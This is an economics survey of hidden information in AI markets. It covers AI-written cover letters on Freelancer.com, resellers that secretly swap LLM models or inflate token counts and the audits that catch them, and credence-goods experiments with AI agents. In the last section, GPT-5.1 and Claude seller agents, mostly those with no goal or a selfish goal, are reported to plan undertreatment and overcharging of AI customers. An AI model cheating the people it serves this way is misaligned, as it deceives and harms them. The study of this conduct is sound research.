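In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave some subscribers a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job in one click. Employers can't see who has used it. The table compares applications from before ChatGPT's release with those from after late March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
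| Price cut that helps as much as one standard deviation in score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None |

Letters written with the tool scored 11.9 on average. Scores across all letters varied more than before, but the differences reflected effort less closely. Among letters written with the tool, the ones that took longer scored lower. Time spent on an application still predicted a five-star result, but employers can't see how long an applicant took.

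Applications per job also more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, and AI changed coding work itself. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, reduced the effect of such changes by looking only at the eight months around the tool's launch. They studied 5.8 million applications on the same platform and measured tailoring by how closely a letter's wording matched the job post.

Freelancers on cheaper plans did not have the tool, so they served as a comparison group. Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations, and access to it most helped freelancers who had previously written generic letters. The link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52 per cent, and by 36 per cent even for letters written without the tool. Freelancers who still wrote their own letters therefore benefited less from tailoring them, though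 some letters written without the tool may have been written with ChatGPT.

Employers who had hired on the platform before reacted more strongly than those who hadn't. Cui and colleagues suggest this was because the experienced employers knew better what applications used to look like.

### Who would lose work

These observations show that employers rely less on letters, but not whether abler freelancers lose jobs as a result, because nobody observes ability directly. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, assuming that abler freelancers find it easier to put effort into a letter. From each freelancer's bid and the time spent on the application, they inferred the freelancer's ability and the lowest pay the freelancer would accept. They then simulated the same market with letters that take no effort to write and reveal nothing.

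In the simulation, freelancers in the top fifth by ability win jobs 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Average pay falls by 5 per cent and the number of hires by 1.5 per cent. Freelancers' total gain from trade falls by 4 per cent, while employers gain slightly because lower pay more than makes up for weaker hires. The combined gain falls by 1 per cent.

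This is adverse selection, though much milder than in Akerlof's car market. More able freelancers tend to want higher pay, so they do worse when employers choose mainly on price. Those in the top fifth for both ability and required pay win jobs 24 per cent less often. If more able freelancers usually charged less, employers choosing on price would tend to hire them anyway, and losing the letters as a signal would matter much less.

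The simulation is an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still treated a better letter as worth about $15. "Ability" is the model's estimate based on bids and time spent on applications, which may not match a client's idea of a good programmer.

Data from the real market so far give little support to the simulation. The average winning bid fell from $113 to $108 after ChatGPT's release, much like the simulated drop, but bids in general also fell and competition grew. Cui and colleagues found no change in pay, or in the shares of jobs filled and completed, in the months after the tool's launch. A 1.5 per cent drop in hiring might not show up in their charts, but a 5 per cent drop in pay should be easier to see. But their data end in September 2023, when letters still carried some information, and they don't show whether abler people got the jobs.

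### When AI helps experts more

AI can also make a signal more informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran experiments in which 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with access to ChatGPT. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged how likely each writer was to be an expert, knowing which pieces were written with access to ChatGPT.

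On average, access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 per cent. They put the average chance that someone was an expert at 45 per cent with or without it, but with it they found it harder to tell who the experts were. The evidence that they became less certain is stronger than the evidence that their guesses got worse, because their average squared error hardly changed and the effect on errors is statistically significant only on a logarithmic scale.

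Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT improved the experts' pitches more than the non-experts'. As a result, evaluators judged these writers more accurately by one of two measures. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that knowing a field's vocabulary helps someone with limited English guide the program. In Spence's terms, AI widened the gap in signaling costs between experts and non-experts in this group.

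*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mainly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

Human effort may also improve the chance of a job offer when AI writes the first draft. On Freelancer.com, most freelancers who used the AI cover letter tool sent its letter within a minute. Cui and colleagues found that when the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average chance of 0.44 per cent. The editing may not have caused the difference, because freelancers may edit more when a job suits them.

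### Is anything lost if something else replaces it?

Losing a wasteful signal may do no harm. In Spence's example with equal numbers of each kind of worker, everyone would be better off without schooling as a signal, and a test or a track record might sort people with less waste. Spence accepted that sorting has value and said that judging a signal's efficiency means comparing it with the realistic alternatives.

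Cover letters were a quick way to sort applicants for small jobs. Before ChatGPT, a job drew about 29 applications, which together took about 43 minutes to write. If each applicant had done a half-hour test instead, they would have spent more than 14 hours in total competing for a job that paid about $113. An employer could test only a few applicants, but would need some way to choose them, and the letters helped with that. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, where nobody spends time on letters any more, the combined gain to employers and workers falls despite the time saved. But the simulation doesn't let employers adopt a new test.

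The best evidence that employers replaced cover letters with another signal concerns track records. Cui and colleagues report that the link between a freelancer's reputation score and callbacks grew 22 per cent stronger after the tool's launch, although the link with job offers did not change significantly. In Galdin and Silbert's data, reputation still predicted five-star results after ChatGPT's release, but they estimate that reputation, country and time of application together explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in the ability that letters used to reveal. A good record can help an employer avoid a bad hire, but it is a poor substitute for a letter when many applicants have similar records.

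Newcomers have no track record. In the data from before ChatGPT, 71 per cent of freelancers applied for jobs without ever having won one on the platform. A tailored letter was one of the few ways they could stand out without cutting their price, so a shift towards reputation favours established freelancers.

There is less evidence that employers are turning to tests and interviews. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, access to ChatGPT led evaluators to say they would pay 6 to 9 per cent more, or a little over $2, for a costlier check such as a background investigation. In a follow-up survey, those judging job applicants most often preferred interviews. These are stated preferences, and none of the studies observed employers replacing letters with tests or work samples.

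A take-home test may fail for the same reason as the cover letter, because a language model can write both code and prose. This matters less if the freelancer will also use AI on the job, since the test then measures the kind of work the employer will get. Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could instead hire people for short trial periods and learn from their work. Trials would help little with jobs that take only a few hours, but they could work for longer ones.

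Written applications may be harder to replace as a signal in other markets. Cui and colleagues point out that employers on Freelancer.com can easily consult reviews of past work, whereas first-time job seekers and college applicants may have little else to set them apart.

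## Language-model services: paying for a model the buyer cannot inspect

The language models that write cover letters are sold to customers who can't check what they are getting. Few customers run the best models on their own computers, because the models need expensive hardware and many developers keep theirs secret. Most use an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's program names a model and sends some text, called a prompt. The provider runs the model, returns an answer and charges for each token, which is a word or part of one.

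Developers sell access to their own models, and cloud companies and resellers sell access to other people's. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes OpenRouter, a company that offers hundreds of models through a single API. When several providers sell the same model, OpenRouter can choose between them by price or speed.

### What only the provider sees

A provider could answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer named. It could also run the right model at lower numerical precision, storing each of its billions of numbers with fewer digits. This saves memory and computing time but changes the answers slightly.

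Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a provider could cut the reasoning short to save money or bill for more than the model produced. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, point out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models return only a short summary of their reasoning, although the customer pays for all of it. The provider also splits the text into tokens and reports the count.

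All of these are hidden actions, because the provider takes them after the customer has agreed to the price, and the customer sees only the text and the bill. The provider keeps the savings while the customer gets worse answers or pays more. As with a worker's unseen effort, the result is weak evidence of what the provider did, because even a good model sometimes gives a bad answer.

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens for a model that costs $6 to run, and a smaller model would cost $1. If the provider secretly uses the smaller model for every request, its profit rises from $4 to $9 per million tokens. If it does this for one request in ten, its profit rises to $4.50.

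### Unofficial resellers

Unofficial resellers serve customers in China, Russia and Iran, who can't reach OpenAI's API directly, and some researchers elsewhere who find official prices too high. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, including 116 accepted by conferences and journals. Individuals who don't clearly disclose who they are run 15 of the services.

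Zhang and colleagues audited three popular resellers in depth between September and December 2025. They tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one provider). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of questions from the US medical licensing exam correctly through the official API, but about 37 per cent through the resellers. Its score on a legal test was 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers. The gap was often much smaller for other models. One reseller's scores in mathematics and science averaged 2.64 points below the official ones.

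To check which model was answering, Zhang and colleagues sent each endpoint a set of questions and compared the responses with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the responses matched a different model from the one named. The model that two resellers sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of them charged the official GPT-5 price. In tests on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, 3 per cent of checks on honest endpoints raised a false alarm. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm.

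Some of these mismatches don't look like attempts to save money. Four of the 11 endpoints matched a larger or newer model than the one named, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini. The two that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model that small could hardly score that high, so the fingerprint may have matched them to the wrong substitute.

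The wrong model doesn't explain the drop on the medical test either, because all three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints passed the identity check. Zhang and colleagues suggest the resellers may have run the right model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. The three resellers got almost identical results, so they may have shared a supplier or a default setting.

Higher prices weren't associated with smaller losses of accuracy, so it isn't clear that customers could protect themselves by paying more. But 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest link.

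The audit doesn't show whether official providers deliver what they advertise, because it used their APIs as the standard of comparison. Its detailed results come from three resellers and may not hold for the other 14. It also can't establish intent, because a reseller might send requests to the wrong model by mistake, or its own supplier might have deceived it. Zhang and colleagues call a claim deceptive whenever the fingerprint doesn't match the advertised model, whatever the reason.

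Problems also occur at commercial gateways, which offer many companies' models through one API. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten gateways and found silent model substitutions and charges that differed from the announced prices. They also held long conversations in which they told the model a preference, changed it midway and asked about it at the end. Some gateways did worse than expected on this test, possibly because they dropped part of the conversation to save money.

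### "Damascus" in two tokens or four

A provider can run the model it advertises and still overcharge. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A provider that charges by the token could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. The customer sees the same word either way and can't tell which tokens the model generated.

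In their model, the provider's profit is the payment for the tokens it reports minus the cost of the tokens it generates. Reporting more tokens raises the payment without raising the cost, so a provider paid per token can increase its profit by overstating the count.

Competition can add to the temptation to overstate token counts. If an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, a rival could advertise a price of $8 and report 25 per cent more tokens than it generated. Customers would pay the same at both, but the rival would look 20 per cent cheaper. This works only if customers compare prices per token. Anyone who sent the same requests to both providers and compared the bills would find no saving.

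Requiring providers to disclose how likely the model was to choose each token would let customers challenge an implausible split. Artola Velasco and colleagues found that this would limit overcharging but not always make it unprofitable. In tests with a small Llama model, set to give unusually varied answers, a dishonest provider could still report up to 11.2 per cent more tokens under a loose standard of plausibility, and up to 0.28 per cent more under the strictest standard they tried.

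### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues also worked out which prices would entirely remove the provider's incentive to misreport tokens. They assumed that the bill is the sum of a price for each token, and that the provider can misreport the tokens but not change the text.

If one way of splitting "Damascus" into tokens cost more than another, a provider whose model had used the cheaper split would gain by reporting the more expensive one. To remove that incentive, every split of the same text must cost the same. Since one possible split is into single letters, the price of "Dam" must equal the sum of the prices of "D", "a" and "m", and the same goes for every other token. The bill then depends only on how often each character appears in the answer. If all characters have the same price, customers pay for the length of the text, which they can count themselves.

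A provider's costs would still depend on the number of tokens, so its profit margin would vary from answer to answer. Suppose again that it charges $10 per million tokens and spends $6, a margin of 40 per cent. If its tokens contain four characters on average, it could charge $2.50 per million characters instead. An answer with five characters per token would then bring in $12.50 per million tokens, a margin of 52 per cent. An answer with two characters per token would bring in only $5 per million tokens, so the provider would lose $1.

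Answers in languages other than English tend to have fewer characters per token. Artola Velasco and colleagues applied a price per character to a small Llama model's answers in many languages. From a starting margin of 40 per cent, the average margin stayed about the same, and 93.3 per cent of the answers remained profitable.

With a single price per character, English speakers would subsidise customers whose languages cost more to serve, and a rival could attract the English speakers with a lower price. Insurers face the same problem when they charge high-risk and low-risk customers the same price. The theorem allows different prices for different characters, so a provider could charge more for Chinese characters than for Latin letters. That wouldn't help much with Finnish, which shares most of its letters with English.

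Charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from substituting a cheaper model or padding its answers. When the provider hides the model's reasoning, customers also can't count the characters in it.

In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 15 third-party services for padded answers. They asked each service 20 questions, both with and without an instruction that normally makes answers longer. If a provider is already stretching its answers, the instruction should add little length. Seven of the 15 services showed this pattern. In tests on four open models, the method raised false alarms in less than 2 per cent of audits on average.

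All seven of these services sold newer GPT models, while none of the four that sold GPT-4o mini showed the pattern. Differences between the models may therefore explain part of the result. Chen and colleagues don't regard the result as proof that any provider deliberately pads its answers.

### Paying for good answers

Customers could instead pay according to the quality of the answers. Artola Velasco and colleagues describe a pay-for-performance proposal by Eden Saig, Ohad Einav and Inbal Talgam-Cohen, who modelled a provider that can secretly use a cheaper model than the one it charges for. As with a bonus for unseen effort, the extra pay for good answers must make using the promised model worth its extra cost.

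How much extra pay this takes depends on how well the customer's questions separate the two models. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, the model that one reseller sold as GPT-4o mini matched the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers tested both models on advanced science questions, GPT-4o mini got 44.61 per cent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 42.93 per cent.

Suppose a provider saves one cent per question by using Qwen2.5-7B instead of the GPT-4o mini it promised. GPT-4o mini raises the chance of a right answer by only 1.68 percentage points, so the customer would have to pay about 60 cents per right answer to make it worthwhile for the provider to keep its promise. On a mathematics competition, where GPT-4o mini scored 14.44 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33 per cent, 9 cents would be enough. If the two models do almost equally well on a customer's questions, the customer would do better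 to buy the cheaper one openly.

Somebody also has to judge the answers. This is easy for mathematics problems with known solutions. But a customer who grades essays and pays less for bad ones has a reason to give unfairly low grades.

### What text-only tests detect

Under standard per-token pricing, customers have to rely on audits, and the auditor usually sees only the text the provider returns. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much, because models rarely report their own size or precision correctly.

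In 2025 the outlook for such audits was poor. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained programs to distinguish a model's writing from that of the same model at lower precision, but the programs did no better than guessing. They also tried a statistical test that compares batches of answers. When the lower-precision version supplied 20 per cent of the answers, the test flagged the provider about 5 per cent of the time, as often as it would flag an honest one.

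By October 2026, text-only audits could detect much rarer substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each answer was. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, which can make all of its answers somewhat more or less surprising. The method adjusts for this and counts the answers that still stand out.

The table shows how often an audit of 200 ordinary requests detected a simulated provider that claimed to use Qwen3.8-27B but sent some requests to a different model.

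| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, run by an outside company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its own developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows involve the same substitute model, so an auditor's chances of detecting the substitution depend on how a company runs a model as well as on which model it runs.

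Rare substitution is hard to catch because a sample contains few substituted answers, and many of those look normal. In the tests in the table, the auditor flagged a provider only if more than five of the 200 answers stood out, because honest providers sometimes produce a few odd answers. Suppose 40 per cent of a substitute's answers stand out. If the provider substitutes 5 per cent of the time, the sample contains ten substituted answers and about four stand out, which is usually too few. If it substitutes 25 per cent of the time, about 20 stand out.

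Doubling the sample from 200 to 400 requests raised the auditor's chance of catching the outside company's version, when it answered 10 per cent of requests, from 69 to 93 per cent. Rare substitution also earns the provider less. In the earlier example, replacing one request in ten added 50 cents of profit instead of $5. An audit that catches only frequent substitution can therefore limit a dishonest provider's gains.

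### False alarms and closed models

Mei and colleagues also tried their audit on 26 real endpoints that they had no reason to suspect. Each endpoint triggered an alarm in at most 6.9 per cent of audits, and usually far fewer. But a provider that openly adds its own instructions to customers' requests triggered an alarm in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with longer ones. Whether those were false alarms depends on what the provider promised.

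What counts as the same model is often unclear. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared pairs of providers selling the same model and found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attributed to numerical precision and software. A customer who wants a particular precision would need the contract to specify it before a test could show a breach.

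Mei and colleagues' method requires a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-5. Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method requires only a trusted endpoint. They ask both the trusted and the suspect endpoint for random numbers or strings, then compare the answers, because each model's supposedly random answers follow their own pattern. When a provider replaced 30 per cent of its answers with another model's, the method detected the substitution 85 per cent of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent. These figures apply only to pairs of models that the method can tell apart well.

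Auditors can check token counts too. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposed that a trusted auditor compare the reported number of tokens with the number the model would normally use for the same text. In the paper's experiments, the auditor caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers while keeping the risk of wrongly accusing an honest one below 5 per cent. The auditor must know how likely the model is to choose each token, so the developer of a closed model would have to cooperate.

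Hoque and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider can defeat audits that rely on its own reports. They recommend evidence that the provider doesn't control, such as hardware attestation or a rerun by a third party.

### Certified hardware or a second run

Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed part of the processor and issue a signed statement of what is running there, a process called attestation. The customer can check the statement against a published digital fingerprint of the genuine model. Cai and colleagues found that, with a small Llama model, this protection reduced tokens per second by 15 per cent when the chip handled one request at a time, but by less than 3 per cent when it handled 64 at once, as a busy provider would.

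A third party could instead run a sample of the same requests on its own copy of the model, which keeps costs down and requires no special chips from the provider. It would have to compare the answers statistically rather than look for exact matches. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to various API services and to their own copies of two open models, using settings meant to remove randomness, and the answers never matched exactly. A statistical comparison may miss rare substitution. The third party also needs access to the model, which a developer may refuse to share, and to customers' requests, which may be private.

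Attestation is stronger because it can cover every request, but the customer has to trust the chip maker, the provider has to agree to take part, and somebody has to publish the genuine model's fingerprint. An attestation that covers only the model also wouldn't reveal hidden instructions to write longer answers.

Attestation could signal honesty, because a provider that uses a cheaper model can't copy a valid hardware statement. Zhang and colleagues report that several resellers display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, but a dishonest reseller can copy a badge for free. If attestation is cheap for honest providers, customers have reason to suspect providers that don't offer it.

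### Are honest providers being undercut?

Cheating by some providers doesn't by itself make a lemons market. Honest providers would also have to lose business because customers can't recognise them.

Zhang and colleagues compare the reseller market to a market for lemons because providers know which model they use, while customers see only a name and a price. This difference in knowledge does not show that honest resellers are leaving, as they would in a market for lemons. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing, but they may not have been the honest ones.

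Undercutting seems likely because software that sends requests to the cheapest provider of a named model treats all providers as selling the same thing. A provider that secretly cuts its costs can lower its price and win customers automatically. A reseller that buys access at the official price can't honestly charge less than that for long.

On the other hand, Mei and colleagues' false-alarm tests suggest that honest providers can survive competition. They tested 26 endpoints from independent providers selling the same two open models on OpenRouter. They assumed that these providers were honest, and the results support that assumption. If one of the providers had sent a quarter of its requests to another developer's model, almost every audit of it would have raised an alarm. The providers could still have been using a close relative of the advertised model, which the method sometimes misses.

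Customers of companies that serve open models are well protected, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the same model and compare the answers. Customers of unofficial resellers can't do this with a closed model, and those in countries without official access can't easily switch to the original seller. Honest sellers are therefore more likely to be undercut in the resale market. To find out whether they are, researchers would have to test the same resellers repeatedly, record their prices and sales, and see whether those that pass lose customers to cheaper ones that fail.

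## Expert services: AI sellers who diagnose and treat AI buyers

A motorist whose car won't start doesn't know which repair to order, so the mechanic finds the fault, chooses the repair and writes the bill. Afterwards the motorist can tell that the car runs, but not whether it needed everything on the bill. Customers of a language-model service, by contrast, know which model they ordered, even if they can't tell which one answered.

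Economists call this kind of expert service a credence good, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) defines as one whose buyers can tell how much it helped them, but not whether it was what they needed. A used car is different, because buyers can discover its faults by driving it for a while. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) count doctors, lawyers, taxi drivers, computer specialists and financial advisers among the sellers of credence goods. AI systems already do some of this work, and AI agents could also buy it on people's behalf.

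### Three ways to cheat a motorist

Suppose a car won't start because either a cable is loose or the starter motor is dead. A mechanic who only tightens the cable when the starter is dead undertreats the customer, who pays and still has a car that won't start. Replacing a working starter when the cable is loose is overtreatment. Tightening the cable and billing for a new starter is overcharging. Undertreatment and overtreatment waste work or parts, while overcharging only moves money from the customer to the garage, unless fear of it keeps motorists away.

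Dulleck and colleagues cite a field study of garages that found all three. They also cite Swiss figures showing that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This suggests that patients who know less get more surgery.

### Four sellers and four customers

Dulleck and colleagues turned the problem into a game for people, and Erlei and Meub (2026) had AI agents play it in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. If the service is car repair, four sellers each post a price for a small repair and a price for a big one, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. Each of four customers has a small or big fault with equal probability and doesn't know which. The customers see all the prices, and each picks a seller or stays at home, which is worth 1.6.

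The seller always diagnoses the fault correctly. A small repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only a small fault, while a big repair costs 6 and fixes either. A working car is worth 10 to the customer and a broken one nothing, and the customer pays whether or not the repair works. The right repair creates a gain of 8 for a small fault and 4 for a big one, so the total gain averages 24 when all four customers get the right repair. If all four stay at home, they get 6.4 in total.

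With no rules, a seller can do either repair and charge either price. Once a customer has come in, the seller earns most by doing the small repair and charging for the big one. A customer who expects this has an even chance of getting a working car. That chance is worth 5 on average, so the customer will pay at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. At a price of 3, the seller makes 1 and the customer 2. Everyone trades, but no big fault gets fixed, and buyers and sellers together earn 12.

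Suppose customers can verify which repair the seller did. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) suggests, for example, that a garage could put the old parts in the boot. With verification, the seller must charge the price of the repair it did, so it can't overcharge. Which repair it is tempted to do depends on the mark-up, which is the price minus the cost of the repair. At prices of 5 for the small repair and 7 for the large one, the mark-ups are 3 and 1. The seller therefore earns more by doing the small repair every time, and customers can work this out from the prices.

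At prices of 3 and 7, both mark-ups are 1, so the seller gains nothing by cheating, and the theory assumes that it does the right repair. Customers earn 5 on average, compared with at most 2 from a seller who does only small repairs and 3 from one who does only big repairs. Sellers with equal mark-ups therefore win all the customers, and the market earns 24.

Under liability, the seller must get the car running, so it can't undertreat. But it can still charge the price of a big repair for a small one, so customers expect to pay that price every time. The right repairs cost the seller 4 on average. Competition brings the price down to 5, which leaves the seller a profit of 1 and the customer a gain of 5, and the total gain in the market is again 24.

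Liability works so well in this game because a car that still won't start proves that the seller undertreated it. A penalty for that result therefore never falls on an honest seller, as with Holmström's idle workers.

### A single visit

Erlei and Meub filled all eight roles with copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. All sellers in a market had the same instructions about goals. In some markets they received no goal, and in the others they were told to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the total payoff of both. Erlei and Meub ran 50 markets for each combination of goal and rules, 600 in all. The table shows the average prices for a small and a big repair, and how many customers came.

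| Sellers' goal | No rules | Verifiable repairs | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 5 and 8, nobody | 4 and 7, everybody | 8 and 8, everybody |
| Own payoff | 5 and 7, nobody | 5 and 9, nobody | 8 and 8, everybody |
| Fairness | 4 and 8, nobody | 6 and 8, nobody | 6 and 8, everybody |
| Total payoff | 2 and 6, almost everybody | 2 and 3, everybody | 2 and 6, everybody |

Without rules, a customer who expected cheating at a price of 8 would lose 3 on average, so it made sense to stay out of the market. The sellers had to decide in advance how they would treat each customer, and sellers with no goal or a selfish goal always planned to do the small repair and charge for the big one. The fairness-minded sellers planned to treat almost everybody properly, but customers saw only the prices and avoided them too.

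Sellers who cared about the total payoff attracted customers by charging very little. When repairs were verifiable, they charged 3 for a big repair that cost them 6.

The results for verifiable repairs contradict the theory. Sellers with no goal charged 4 for a small repair and 7 for a large one, which rewards small repairs. A customer who recognized this incentive would expect to earn 1 and stay away, but every customer came, and the sellers cheated them. The selfish sellers set equal mark-ups of 3, and no customers came. Erlei and Meub conclude that AI customers respond to the level of prices and ignore what the mark-ups imply about a seller's incentives. Customers were still better off avoiding the selfish sellers, who planned to undertreat even though it would have earned them nothing extra. Their customers would have earned an average of 0.

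Liability brought every customer into the market, as the theory predicts, but competition did not lower the price to 5. At a price of 8, the seller keeps 4 of the average gain of 6 and the customer gets 2, barely more than for staying out of the market.

Liability also brought customers in when the sellers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) had earlier run the same one-visit game with that model, in 40 markets of each kind. Every customer came under liability and none came without it, whatever the sellers' goal. The goal of maximising the total payoff therefore brought customers in with GPT-5.1 but not with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had charged more.

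The prompt may also have nudged the sellers without a goal, since it reminded them that there would be no future visits and that they had no legal obligation to solve the customer's problem. A model that sells repairs for a real company would have longer instructions and might behave better or worse.

### Sixteen rounds

Erlei and Meub then had groups of eight agents play 16 rounds together, with 15 markets for each combination of conditions. They left out liability because it had already restored trade. In half of the markets, customers could recognise a seller they had used before, but without public ratings they never learned how it had treated others.

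Customers came back when the market ran for repeated rounds. With selfish sellers and no rules, almost no customers came in the first round, but the sellers then cut their prices, and from the fourth round on almost all of them came. The pattern was much the same for sellers with no goal. Both kinds of seller kept cheating, though, and nearly every customer who needed a big repair got a small one.

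Customers came back before prices had fallen far enough to make it worthwhile. They paid selfish sellers 3.95 on average. A customer who always gets the small repair has an even chance of a working car, so at that price they can expect to earn 1.05, less than the 1.6 for staying at home. With sellers who had no goal, the average price was 4.66 and the expected gain was only 0.34.

Letting customers recognise sellers did little to reduce cheating. Sellers with no goal undertreated 87 per cent of big faults, down from nearly all, and selfish sellers still undertreated every one. In standard theory, this kind of reputation has little effect when everyone knows which round is the last. A seller has no reason to be honest in round 16, the last round, so customers will expect cheating then whatever happened before. That removes the reason to be honest in round 15, and so on back to the first round.

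### People in the same game

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play the 16-round game for money under every combination of four conditions: liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and recognisable sellers. The table compares people with AI agents when sellers compete, customers can't recognise them, and neither liability nor verifiability applies.

| Players | Customers who trade | Big faults undertreated | Average price paid | Seller's income per round | Customer's income per round |
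|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 73% | 5.35 | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| AI, no goal | 77% | 100% | 4.66 | 2.04 | 1.61 |
| AI, own payoff | 67% | 100% | 3.95 | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| AI, fairness | 100% | 2% | 4.37 | −0.01 | 5.55 |
| AI, total payoff | 100% | 6% | 3.43 | −0.82 | 6.23 |

Human sellers differed from one another much more than AI sellers did. In a version with no rules and one seller per customer, 27 per cent of human sellers did the right repair in all 16 rounds, while a similar share did only small repairs. Nearly all AI sellers with the same goal did the same thing. AI customers also went to fewer sellers. In the AI markets with no goal, sellers who had any customers served three on average, compared with only one or two in the human markets.

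Sellers with the fairness or total-payoff goal almost never undertreated buyers, but without rules neither kind of seller made money. A firm would be unlikely to keep running an agent that loses money on its customers. The sellers with the fairness goal also overtreated about a quarter of small faults.

Fairness-minded sellers did better when repairs were verifiable, earning 0.85 a round, compared with 0.69 for sellers with no goal and 0.54 for selfish ones. Erlei and Meub see this as a promising direction for designing such markets. But all four sellers in a market had the same goal, so the figures don't show how one selfish seller would do among three fair ones.

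Among people, liability was by far the strongest remedy. Dulleck and colleagues measured efficiency as the share of the possible gains from trade that a market achieved. With one seller per customer, efficiency was 0.18 without either remedy, 0.84 with liability and 0.16 with verifiability. Verifiability did better when sellers competed, raising efficiency from 0.13 to 0.34, or from 0.14 to 0.46 if customers could also recognise sellers.

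People seldom set the equal mark-ups that are supposed to make verifiability work. With one seller per customer, sellers most often charged 6 for a small repair and 8 for a big one. These prices split the gain equally if the seller is honest, but they make small repairs more profitable than big ones. Sellers who did choose prices of 4 and 8, which give equal mark-ups, overtreated 38 per cent of small faults. At those prices, an honest small repair leaves the customer 6 better off and the seller 2, while an unnecessary big one leaves both 2 better off. A seller who dislikes earning less than the customer can therefore close the gap by overtreating, without losing any money.

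### Two surprising results

Erlei and Meub report that AI markets with no rules and no goal for the sellers reached an efficiency of 0.47, compared with 0.13 for people, even though the AI sellers cheated more. They also report that verifiability, which helped people in competitive markets, lowered efficiency in these AI markets to 0.09. Something other than the agents' behavior explains much of both results.

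The first comparison uses a different baseline for each experiment. In the human experiment, both sellers and customers received 1.6 for staying out, so Dulleck and colleagues counted only what a market earned above 12.8, while Erlei and Meub counted everything above 6.4. Total market income was almost the same, at 14.3 a round for people and 14.6 for the AI agents.

The market's income also depends on the mix of faults. When sellers do only small repairs, each small fault adds 8 to that income and each big fault subtracts 2. The design called for equal numbers of small and big faults, but the incomes Erlei and Meub report fit only if the numbers were unequal. The table shows the share of small faults these incomes imply, and what the markets would have earned with an even mix if the agents had behaved the same way.

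| Sellers' goal and market | Reported income per round | Implied share of small faults | Income with an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal, no rules | 14.6 | 63% | 10.7 |
| No goal, recognisable sellers | 20.2 | 73% | 12.7 |
| No goal, verifiable repairs | 8.0 | 40% | 11.9 |
| Own payoff, no rules | 15.2 | 69% | 10.1 |
| Own payoff, recognisable sellers | 9.8 | 47% | 10.8 |
| Own payoff, verifiable repairs | 9.9 | 45% | 11.7 |

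Hundreds of independent draws would rarely stray this far from half, so markets in the same condition may have shared a sequence of faults. Correcting the results to an even mix of faults removes the large swings. Verifiability then helps slightly instead of doing harm, and so does letting customers recognise sellers, which had seemed to hurt markets with selfish sellers badly. The correction is only approximate, because agents who had seen a different sequence of faults might have set other prices or stayed out of the market more often.

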